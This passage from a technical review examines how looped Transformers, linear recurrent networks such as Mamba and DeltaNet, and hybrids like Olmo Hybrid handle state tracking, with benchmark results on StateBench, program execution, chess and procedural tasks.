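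A chain of thought of only $\log n$ tokens is not enough for the cup game unless TC0 equals NC1. A loop can do more per step because it passes on the vectors at all positions, while a written token passes on only one symbol. With polynomially many written tokens, however, a Transformer can solve every problem in P, which looped networks probably can't do if the number of loops grows only as a power of $\log n$.

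Looping may also help with learning, because the network has to use the same weights at every step. An ordinary Transformer lacks this constraint, which is the missing induction bias that Ebrahimi and colleagues described. *Inside the Loop* (2026) tested this on a task where a network follows a chain of links from a starting point and names the point it reaches. It reports that a four-layer block looped eight times learned the task in every run, while a network with 32 separate layers and identical training never did. The 32-layer network succeeded only with a lower learning rate or with labels for its intermediate layers.

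*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained looped networks on parity with up to 20 bits, and they were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40. Each loop can shift the input along by one place and combine the next bit with the running answer, so a string of $n$ bits gets $n$ loops. The training data contained no intermediate parities, but the network was trained to give the answer after 12 loops for a 12-bit string and after 11 for an 11-bit string. This pushes it to learn one step that works however many times it runs.

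To get this result, the researchers told the network how many loops each example needed, added the original input back in at every loop, left out position codes and started training with the shortest strings. At test time they either gave the network the correct number of loops again or chose the loop with the most confident output. Choosing by confidence worked nearly as well on tasks where the output settled once the network had solved the problem, but less well on single examples of other tasks.

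### Why looped networks still break

Later studies found that looped networks generalize only to a limited extent beyond the lengths they were trained on. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some runs on binary addition worked far beyond the training lengths, while others collapsed just past them. Too many loops can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues call this overthinking in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026).

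Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked at what goes wrong inside the network. In one of their tasks, which is close to a word problem, the input names a starting entity and a list of relations, each of which is a fixed rearrangement of the entities. They trained networks on inputs of up to 12 tokens, with only the final answer as a label. One network, built like those of Fan and colleagues, kept the current entity at the position where it gives its answer and moved on to the next relation in each loop. On inputs of 15 tokens, the researchers could read the correct entity at that position after every step.

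On inputs of 30 tokens, the same network got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Replacing its stored state with the one from a run on just the first 20 tokens raised accuracy on those steps to 83.6%. The longer input had degraded the stored state, even though the relations up to that point were identical. The network also rarely recovered from a mistake. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time and nothing corrects it, only about 37% of runs are still right after 100 steps. The networks' error rates also grew with length.

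Some apparent successes don't involve tracking every state. In another task, each step multiplied the state by a number, added 1, and kept the remainder after dividing by $m$. Networks of the kind just described handled longer sequences for $m = 11$ and for every composite $m$ tested, but not for the other primes. Composite numbers allow a shortcut because some steps send different states to the same result. For $m = 50$, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 sends both 3 and 8 to 31, so a network that confuses 3 with 8 before this step still gets the right answer. The cup game allows no such shortcut, because a swap never turns two different rows into the same row.

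Results on five objects are poor so far. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that a looped Transformer with one loop per symbol got 68.2% of S5 sequences right at length 40, which was within its training range, and none at length 1,000. These networks were baselines in a paper arguing for a different method, so better training might improve the figures. They still show that having enough sequential steps doesn't guarantee accurate tracking.

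### Learning with written steps, then removing them

In internalization, researchers first train a network to write its intermediate states, then remove those states from the training data a few at a time until the network has to answer without writing any. Deng and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to counters and to rearrangements of three objects.

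Suppose a network is trained to add the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 on a counter that wraps at 5. It first learns to write the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. Each later stage drops the first remaining total, so the network writes 3, 3, 1, 0, then 3, 1, 0, and eventually only 0. The first token it writes has to cover one more update at each stage, which is a much smaller jump than learning the whole sum from the final answer alone.

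The networks had four layers, and the sequences had 15, 20 or 25 updates. Each setting had 30 runs, and a run succeeded if its accuracy on new sequences was above 95%. Training on final answers alone failed, while training with all the written states succeeded. Internalization often succeeded too, in some cases with a single layer. At a fixed number of parameters, wide networks learned more reliably than deep ones, and 25-layer networks did badly. This suggests that the networks find a parallel shortcut rather than replacing each written state with a layer that computes it.

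Counters that wrap at a prime number were the hardest. Networks succeeded less often on counters that wrap at 11 and 13 than on those that wrap at 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest this is because a network can split a counter into smaller ones. For example, it can track a counter that wraps at 15 using one that wraps at 3 and one that wraps at 5. They proved that the width needed grows with the sum of these parts, which is 8 in this case. This explanation fits the results for 14 and 15 but not 16, which is a power of 2 and can't be split this way.

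Internalized networks are less reliable on unusual inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues tested the networks on sequences whose numbers had an unusual total, without changing the length. Networks that wrote out all their states were almost unaffected, but internalized networks passed this test far less often, and in two example runs accuracy fell further as the researchers removed more steps. Deeper networks had the same weakness on the counters that wrap at 3 and 5. Similarly, the parity networks of Liu and colleagues failed on strings with unusual numbers of ones. Tsilivis and colleagues did prove that a simplified one-layer network can internalize parity perfectly, but its feed-forward part can already tell odd numbers from even ones, which is probably what trained networks get wrong.

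Removing the steps gradually may not be necessary. In another experiment, the researchers trained a single network on a mixture of full, shortened and missing chains of thought, with a hint in each example about how long the answer should be. It learned both to answer directly and to write out every state.

Even if internalization works well, the final network still answers in one forward pass, so the limits on fixed depth apply to it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and bounds how often any fixed-depth network can correctly compute the result of a random sequence of even rearrangements of five objects. The theorem it relies on implies that, at infinitely many sequence lengths, such a network does barely better than guessing at random among the 60 possible results.

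## Do recurrent and hybrid models escape the limit?

Recurrent networks update their memory at every token, which gives them the sequential steps that a Transformer lacks. Classic recurrent networks such as LSTMs can run any finite automaton, and the LSTMs in the earlier experiments learned parity easily. But these networks' updates include a nonlinear function, for example one that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Applying such a function a thousand times generally takes a thousand sequential steps, which makes training on long texts slow.

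### Recurrence that runs in parallel

Linear recurrent networks keep the nonlinear functions between layers but take them out of the memory update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t .$$

Here $h$ is the memory, $A_t$ is a matrix and $b_t$ is the new information from token $t$. Two updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form:

$$h_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

The hardware can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs before computing the memory's contents, just as we merged the swaps in the cup game. The depth of a single layer now grows with the input length $n$, but only as $\log n$, which is enough for the cup game.

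Whether the network can use this extra depth depends on the matrices $A_t$. The early S4 design uses the same matrix for every token. The later Mamba design uses a matrix that depends on the token but is diagonal, so each number in the memory is multiplied by its own factor and the numbers never mix. Both are state-space models, whose recurrent design suggested that they could track state as well as the older networks.

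Merrill and colleagues proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba cannot. At logarithmic precision, they can solve only problems in TC0, the same limit that applies to Transformers. The argument has five steps:

1. Written out in full, the memory after $i$ tokens is a sum of $i$ terms, one for each token $j$. The term for token $j$ is $b_j$ multiplied by all the later matrices, $A_i \cdots A_{j+1}$.
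2. In S4 the matrices are all the same, so this product is a power of one matrix. Circuits in TC0 can compute powers of a matrix of fixed size.
3. In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so each entry of the product is an ordinary product of numbers. Circuits in TC0 can multiply $n$ numbers.
4. A circuit can compute all $i$ terms at once and then add them up, as in the proof for attention.
5. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is constant.

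Earlier work had shown that networks like S4 can simulate any recurrent network, but it allowed them unlimited layers.

The argument no longer holds if each token can have its own full matrix. A five-by-five matrix can represent any rearrangement of five cups, so multiplying these matrices in order solves the S5 word problem. Merrill and colleagues proved that a single layer of this kind can run any finite automaton.

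They also trained networks to compose even rearrangements of five objects. To exceed 90% accuracy, S4, Mamba and Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, but a one-layer classic recurrent network and a one-layer version of S4 with input-dependent matrices did not. The pattern held on a soluble task with the same number of operations. Limited expressivity may not explain why S4, Mamba and Transformers needed more layers on the soluble task, since TC0 circuits can solve such tasks.

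### Updates that flip signs

The matrix must depend on the input, but that alone is not enough. The simplest way to compute parity is to start with 1 and multiply by −1 whenever a 1 arrives. On the string 1011, the memory goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and −1, and a negative result means an odd number of ones. This takes a single bit of memory at any length. But most linear recurrent networks, including Mamba, only allowed factors between 0 and 1, so they could not flip the sign.

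Grazzi and colleagues showed why this matters. Suppose the network halves its memory and adds 1 each time it reads a 1. On a string of ones, the memory goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With fixed precision it eventually stops changing, but the parity changes with every new 1. Multiplying by other factors between 0 and 1 causes the same problem.

They proved that full matrices have this limit too if all their eigenvalues are positive or zero. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in a particular direction, and a negative one reverses them. Negative eigenvalues let a model solve parity but aren't enough for counting modulo 3. Counting modulo 3 takes something like a rotation, which diagonal matrices of real numbers can't produce, however many layers the model has.

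DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, uses matrices that are not diagonal:

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top ,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, $k_t$ is a vector of length 1 computed from the token, and $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of $\beta_t$ to run from 0 to 2, which adds no computing cost. The effect is easiest to see with two numbers in memory and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$:

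| $\beta$ | Effect | Memory (3, 7) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | (3, 7) |
| 1 | both numbers become their average | (5, 5) |
| 2 | the numbers swap places | (7, 3) |

Swapping numbers, unlike averaging them, preserves the information about which number was where. Every move in the cup game is a swap, so one layer can follow the game for any number of moves.

Grazzi and colleagues trained Mamba and DeltaNet on parity with strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on up to 256. In the best of three runs, allowing negative factors took both models from guessing to perfect accuracy. On arithmetic modulo a fixed number, DeltaNet improved from 0.31 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but Mamba reached only 0.24. In the cup game, a one-layer DeltaNet with sign flips learned the task fully when the input contained only swaps. A five-layer DeltaNet without sign flips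 barely generalized beyond its training length of 32.

General rearrangements of five objects are harder because a single rearrangement can take up to four swaps. When each rearrangement was one token, none of the networks got a whole sequence of 30 right. A network can get around this by applying several updates per token, which increases computation in proportion to the number of updates. Julien Siems and colleagues used this approach in a 2025 design called DeltaProduct. Grazzi and colleagues proved that with enough updates per token, such networks can run any finite automaton, although their construction can need a number of layers exponential in the number of states. Another option is to spread each rearrangement over several tokens. With four tokens for each, the five-layer DeltaNet worked well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

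### Gated DeltaNet

Most of the recent work on combining recurrence with attention uses a version called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a matrix $S$ that works like a small lookup table:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t .$$

The layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from each token, as in attention. If $\beta_t$ is 1, the layer erases the value stored under $k_t$ and writes $v_t$ there instead, so the key works as an overwritable register. If $\beta_t$ is 2, the layer flips the sign of the stored value before adding $v_t$. The gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, scales the whole table, which lets the network forget everything at once. The output $y_t$ is the value the table returns for the query $q_t$.

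*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a proof that Gated DeltaNet with sign flips can solve every finite state-tracking task, even at fixed precision. However, several released language models, including Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet without sign flips.

### Rounding can replace a sign flip

Versions without sign flips turn out to be less limited than they seemed. The proof by Grazzi and colleagues assumes that the network multiplies exactly, but real networks round. The StateBench paper gives an example in which the network rounds every product to two decimal places and multiplies its memory by this matrix whenever it reads a 1:

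$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a DeltaNet matrix with $\beta = 1$, so it has no negative eigenvalue. If the memory starts at (0.12, 0.15), multiplying by the matrix and rounding each product gives (0.04 + 0.07, 0.06 + 0.10) = (0.11, 0.16). Multiplying again gives (0.12, 0.15), so the memory alternates forever, as parity requires. With exact arithmetic, it would move to (0.1152, 0.1536) and stay there.

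A second example, which doesn't need rounding, combines two updates whose eigenvalues are all positive. One adds the second number in memory to the first, and the other then subtracts the new first number from the second. Together they turn $(x, y)$ into $(x+y, -x)$, which behaves like a rotation. Starting from (1, 0), the memory goes through (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) before it returns to (1, 0). Any other starting memory also comes back after six rounds, so the network can count modulo 6 and thus compute parity. DeltaNet cannot make these updates, but they show that several sign-preserving updates per token can compute parity even though a single one cannot.

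So Gated DeltaNet without sign flips can solve every aperiodic task and at least some soluble ones. Which other soluble tasks it can solve is an open question. The rounding example might help explain why such networks did well on StateBench's counters. But it was built by hand, so it doesn't show that trained networks use rounding this way, and its values only work in one number format.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

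A recurrent network discards information before later input shows which details are needed, so it is weak at copying long texts and finding single items in them. A Transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token, so it can look up any detail when a question comes.

Steifer gives a simple proof of the limit with a task where a network reads $n$ bits, then a position $j$, and has to output the XOR of the string's parity and bit $j$. On the string 1011 with $j = 2$, the parity is 1 and the bit is 0, so the answer is 1. The answers for all $n$ positions together narrow the string down to at most two candidates. Since $j$ comes after the string, the network's memory has to distinguish at least $2^{n-1}$ strings, which takes $n-1$ bits. With less memory, a chain of thought doesn't help, however long it is, because the network has already lost the information it needs when it starts writing.

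This limit is high for large models. In Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, one Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 550,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold 8.8 million bits, while 64,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 amount to about a million. In practice, models lose information much sooner. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model of the same size with about as much training, scored 68% at 4,000 tokens, 24% at 16,000 and 0% at 64,000. Olmo Hybrid, which also has attention layers, fell from 93% to 85% over the same range. The two models had different training data, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

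### What recurrence and attention can do together

Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, the April 2026 paper that introduced the model, Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Their example is a short program:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 1]` | a list that can be very long |
| `a, b, c, d, e = 3, 0, 4, 1, 2` | five positions in the list, counted from 0 |
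| `a, c = c, a` | the first of many swaps |
| `bits[a]` | what is the value? |

After the swap, `a` is 4, so the answer is 1. A network that ignored the swap would look up position 3 and answer 0. The task needs attention if the list is long, and recurrence if there are many swaps (assuming TC0 is smaller than NC1). A hybrid can track the five positions through the swaps and then look up the right bit, or look up all five bits first and then track the bits through the swaps.

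They also proved, more generally, that a hybrid with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in NC1 if it has polynomially many padding tokens. The proof uses Barrington's theorem in the opposite direction from the argument against Transformers. The attention layers translate the problem into a sequence of swaps of five objects, and a Gated DeltaNet layer composes the swaps.

In small training experiments on such programs, the hybrid was essentially perfect at every length tested, up to 128 swaps and 128 bits. The Transformer failed as the number of swaps grew. The recurrent network failed as the list got longer, and at 128 bits it looked up the right value 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Without sign flips, the hybrid's accuracy on the combined task fell to 57% at length 128, and the recurrent network got only about 22% of plain swap problems right, where guessing among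 five values gives 20%. The training data included checks that revealed the state partway through each program.

Steifer's task gives a similar separation, and the proof doesn't assume that TC0 is smaller than NC1. The hybrid needs only one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers to answer without writing any intermediate steps. It doesn't need sign flips if each bit appears twice in the input. A mixed architecture could make chains of thought much shorter on tasks of this kind, though the proof allows different weights for each input length and doesn't cover training.

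### Recurrence in a side stream

In a hybrid, each recurrent layer can't start until the layers before it finish. If merging the updates from $n$ tokens takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds per layer, 1,024 tokens take about 10 rounds per layer, or 320 rounds across 32 recurrent layers. Mohri's Rational Transductors avoid this by keeping the recurrence outside the stack of layers. Because each update depends only on the current token, the model can compute every state of the memory once, at the start, and feed the results into every Transformer layer. With 32 Transformer layers, the total is about 10 + 32 = 42 rounds, if we count each layer as one round.

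Mohri proved that this design can also run any finite automaton, including the one for five cups. It uses two kinds of matrices, which mirror the simple machines in Krohn and Rhodes's theorem. One kind only rotates or reflects the memory, without losing information, which suits counters. The other moves weight between states and can reset them, which suits registers. The memory has only 4 to 32 entries because the number of operations needed to merge full matrices grows with the cube of that size.

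The main disadvantage is that the recurrence can't use anything the Transformer layers have computed. If the effect of an update depends on its context, as it often does in ordinary language, the side stream must compute that effect from the tokens alone. Mohri acknowledges that mixing recurrent and Transformer layers gives more expressive power per parameter.

### Does the extra power help in pretraining?

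Merrill and colleagues designed Olmo Hybrid to be as similar as possible to Olmo 3 7B, an existing Transformer. They replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, with sign flips, and cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 to keep the size and speed about the same. Both models were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer.

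At the end of this stage the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code, with 17.1 against 19.6. After a second, shorter stage of training on different data, it was ahead in every area:

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 81.3 |
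| General questions | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| RULER at 64,000 tokens, after training on long texts | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Adapting the hybrid to long texts by removing its rotary position embeddings instead raised the last score to 85.0. The first-stage comparison is cleaner because the second stage also differed in other ways, such as batch size.

To separate the effect of the architecture from everything else, they also trained Transformers, purely recurrent networks and hybrids with about 60 million to 1 billion parameters under identical conditions. They fitted each architecture's loss with the formula

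$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants (unrelated to the $A$ and $\beta$ above). With both exponents set to 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, and the uncertainty ranges didn't overlap. The exponent is so small that this 12% difference matters a lot. To shrink the last term to the same value, the Transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens. The full fit projects savings of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion, but the second figure is far outside the range they tested.

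It is less clear that state tracking is the reason. Merrill and colleagues suggest that text contains a large number of separate small tasks, and that a more expressive model can learn more of them, or learn them from fewer examples. But their own comparison of designs provides only mixed support. The figures below are for models of about 1 billion parameters and show the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a correct answer, so lower is better:

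| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, sign flips | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no sign flips | 0.667 |

Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba-2, as the theory suggests. But sign flips, which made a large difference on swaps, made almost none here. Code, where tracking variables should matter most, also had the smallest gain in the full-size comparison. The advantage may come from something else about Gated DeltaNet, such as more stable training, or from simpler kinds of state tracking that don't need sign flips.

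The hybrid's advantage also didn't fully carry over to later training. Merrill and colleagues fine-tuned both models with a recipe developed for Olmo 3. The hybrid kept its lead on general knowledge, but it scored 10.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 20.4% for Olmo 3. They expect that adapting the recipe would help. The hybrid's scores also fell sharply under some standard software settings, and storing its memory in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers brought them back to a similar level. They suspect that small rounding errors build up as the model updates the same memory thousands of times, which attention doesn't do.

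## How well do today's language models track state?

Olmo Hybrid can in principle follow any number of swaps, and small hybrids trained only on StateBench problems learned swaps at the lengths they trained on. These results don't show whether a language model learns to do this from ordinary text. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal also tested language models that had no special training for the benchmark.

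### Open models on StateBench

The open models were Olmo 3 7B, its hybrid version, and smaller models with 275 million or 2.7 billion parameters that the researchers pretrained on the same text. Each model read a list of assignments and chose among five possible final states, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Most training texts had 8,000 tokens or fewer, a final stage used texts of up to 64,000, and the test problems went up to 128,000.

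Every problem comes in six formats with the same underlying updates. One is a short program. In four others, someone copies values between spreadsheet cells, paints cubes, moves people between rooms or sets the colours of lights. The sixth imitates RULER, the long-text test from the previous section, and scatters sentences about "magic numbers" through an unrelated essay. The main results give each model's best accuracy across the six formats, so a user who picked a different format would see lower accuracy.

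| Level | Open models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | high, except for the smallest Transformer | high |
| Aperiodic | about 90% for the two 7B models, lower on long problems | high |
| Soluble | not reliably solved | near zero on long problems |
| General | chance at every length | near zero on long problems |

When values were overwritten, all the open models lost some accuracy even within 8,000 tokens and noticeably more beyond that. Past 64,000 tokens, none scored above about 50%, and one of the models that stayed at about that level was purely recurrent, with only 275 million parameters.

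Both the Transformer and the hybrid failed on swaps, although only the hybrid's architecture can follow them at every length (assuming TC0 is smaller than NC1). Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal found that the level of the problem, its length and the size of the model mattered most. Too few layers can't explain the failures either, because the shortest problems have about ten assignments, which a network could merge in pairs in four rounds, and Olmo 3 7B has many more than four layers. More likely, training on ordinary text does little to make a model learn to follow a run of swaps in a single pass. Choosing among fixed answers also gives a model no obvious opportunity to write out the steps.

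The format made a large difference. Small models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems in the RULER style and close to guessing when the same problems involved spreadsheet cells. The 7B models also handled longer problems in the RULER style. A low score in a single format may therefore partly reflect trouble with the wording.

### Frontier models on StateBench

The researchers also tested four closed models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. These models had to produce the final values instead of choosing from a list. All four did well on the two easier levels. On counters and swaps, accuracy fell as the problems got longer and reached chance, which is close to zero for a free answer, somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. StateBench's typical and longest problems have about 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so this range is very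 roughly 400 to 4,000 assignments.

This failure is hard to interpret because Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal don't report how much reasoning the models could write, whether they had tools, or how long their output could be. A model that could run Python would only have to translate the problem into a program. A model that answered immediately would have to track everything in one forward pass, where the theoretical limits apply. A model that wrote out each step would accumulate small errors, as looped networks do. Even at 99.9% accuracy per update, it would get only about 2% of 4,000-update problems right. It might also reach its output limit, since 4,000 updates at ten tokens each take 40,000 tokens.

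Models became hopeless at counters and swaps in the same range of lengths, which points slightly towards slips or a lack of room. In theory, a Transformer can follow counters but not swaps in a single pass. The two tasks would be much more alike if the model worked through them in written steps, because both would require it to apply every update.

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 were not in the test, so it doesn't measure the strongest models available now.

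### Running programs without tools

An October 2026 benchmark, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, controls these conditions better. It tests whether models can work out what 371 Python and C++ programs do, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. The models couldn't run code or use any other tools. Requests with high reasoning effort had an hour to finish.

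Each of the 400 cases has a program, a short input and a long input that makes the program run for longer. One program, for example, reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates two counts and a running total at every character. It outputs 9 for its short input of 5 characters and 251,502 for its long input of 1,002 characters. The models had to predict the output for each input. For the long input, they also had to give the values of several variables at a chosen point inside a loop and again just after the loop ended.

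The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right. Requests that produced no response count as wrong, and "off" for GPT-5.6 Sol means the lowest reasoning setting available.

| Model and reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
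| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning made by far the largest difference, as the theory of written steps suggests. Without it, Qwen and DeepSeek still got 13% to 15% of the long-run outputs right, but almost none of the variable values. Some final outputs are probably easy to guess, so a correct output is weaker evidence of state tracking than correct variable values partway through.

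The same program was often harder on its longer input. Across 2,397 pairs of Python predictions, a model was right on the short run and wrong on the long one 528 times, and the reverse happened 147 times. For the settings with high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26. But a longer input can also take the program down different branches and produce bigger numbers. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no evidence that models made more errors when a program held more total state, summed over every step of its run. Questions about variables are also harder because the model has to get several values right at once.

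Library code was much harder than contest code. Thirty of the cases run one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, on different inputs. The best model setting got 6 of 120 questions right, and the other six settings got none. One routine can't represent all library code, but the result suggests that the scores in the table would fall further on large, real software.

### Following rules one step at a time

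If a model writes down the state after every update, each step should be easy. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this with finite automata in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*. The prompt lists every rule in the form "from *cat*, on *red*, go to *desk*". Each message then gives the model one action, and the model replies with the new state. Since the previous state is always in the conversation, the model only has to find the right rule and copy its result.

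The models still made mistakes, and the kind of automaton mattered more than its number of states. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on two automata with 80 rules each. With 40 states and 2 actions, it was still right in every run after 50 steps. With 2 states and 40 actions, it had stayed on the correct path in only about half the runs, which corresponds to about 98.6% accuracy per step. The difficulty can't be remembering one of two states. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model confuses the 40 very similar rules for each state.

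When a message contained two actions instead of one, accuracy collapsed, because the model had to work out the state in between without writing it down. Letting the model reason first restored much of the accuracy but used more tokens. Smaller models also got worse at single steps as the conversation went on. A step counted as correct if it followed from the model's own previous state, even when that state was wrong, so the decline suggests that earlier mistakes in the text made later ones more likely.

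These models date from 2025, and a more recent experiment shows that a fairly small model can carry an exact state through a long procedure. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 updates four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, over 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and pass the right numbers from one to the next, because a single wrong digit would make the fingerprint wrong.

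With one provider, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers (62%) were right. To reach that success rate, the model has to handle about 99.75% of calls correctly. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, some because they looped or stopped early and some because the researchers aborted them during development. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

The mistakes resemble those in the cup game. The most common new error came at the end of a round, when the old d becomes a, the old c becomes d, the old b becomes c and a newly computed number becomes b. Seven long runs also skipped from round 39 to round 48, as if the model had lost its place, which none of the successful runs did.

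Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. The runs mostly failed when the software removed this reasoning between calls, and they still failed when Pai and Xian put the identical text in the model's visible messages instead of the separate channel where gpt-oss normally reasons. So the same model can track state well or badly depending on how a provider runs it. In another version, copies of the model did the arithmetic instead of tools, and a majority vote of three decided each result. Most of the remaining failures still came from the model carrying the state.

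### Stories, conversations and chess

Tang and colleagues tested CodeLlama on texts about boxes, a kind of test that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) criticizes such tests as more like puzzles or programs than ordinary reading, and uses natural narratives instead. Models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities in these stories, and large enough models were more accurate than people. Both became less accurate as the situation grew more complicated. The people made mistakes too, so a model could beat them without tracking perfectly.

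A conversation can require state tracking even when nobody describes an update. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond only with "higher" or "lower" to each guess. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model could have played well without a secret number by keeping track of the range that its earlier answers allowed. Gemini 3 Thinking did choose a number, 42, in its written reasoning, but it still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, so writing down the state only helps if the model then uses it. Mozer and colleagues note that developers may have trained other models to avoid this mistake.

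Chess is a harder test. In one task from *ChessQA*, a benchmark by Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), a model is given a position and up to 15 half-moves (single moves by one player) and must give the exact resulting position. Each half-move is written only as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so, as with the cups, the model has to know which piece is on which square. The models had no tools but could write up to 32,000 tokens.

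GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% on 1,100 questions about the rules of chess, 300 of which were tracking questions of this kind. Wen and colleagues don't give a separate score for those 300 in their main results. But the model made only about 33 errors in total, so even if all of them were on tracking questions, it got about 89% of those right. Fifteen half-moves is a short sequence, however, and the frontier models tested on StateBench also did better on shorter problems.

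Positions from real games may also be easier to track than arbitrary ones. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained small networks on 10 million human games to give the exact position after every move. Performance on new human games had almost stopped improving at about 18 million parameters, but on games of the same length made of random legal moves, designs still differed clearly at 43 million. Human games contain common patterns that a network can use in place of careful tracking. The ChessQA sequences also come from real games, but they start after the first 30 half-moves, which excludes the most familiar openings.

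### How much tracking does real code need?

A model that fails on long runs of swaps might still be good enough if real programs rarely contain them. The earlier finding that many CruxEval functions have very high sensitivity, and many very low, is relevant here. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal measured sensitivity by following the path each function takes on its given input, writing out every pass through a loop as separate steps, and counting the steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the result.

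They treat high sensitivity as a sign of the harder levels because of a theorem about word problems. As the sequence gets longer, the share of sensitive positions shrinks towards zero for every aperiodic task, but not for counters or swaps. High sensitivity in a long program therefore suggests something more demanding than overwritten variables.

CruxEval's functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, though, and a short program can be highly sensitive without being hard. For example, a function that sets `y = x + 1`, sets `z = 2 * y` and returns `z` has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing either variable changes the result, but it takes only two steps to follow. Loops can make the sequence of steps longer than the function itself, but the theorem concerns what happens as the number of updates grows without limit. Sensitivities overlap between levels even in StateBench, where some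 aperiodic problems are as high as 0.91 and some problems with swaps are as low as 0.04, so the sensitivity of one program doesn't show which level it belongs to. CruxEval's functions are also generated, so they may not resemble the code in large software projects.

High scores on CruxEval don't settle the matter. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, took 684 of its functions and created ten new inputs for each:

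| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions with every new input right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
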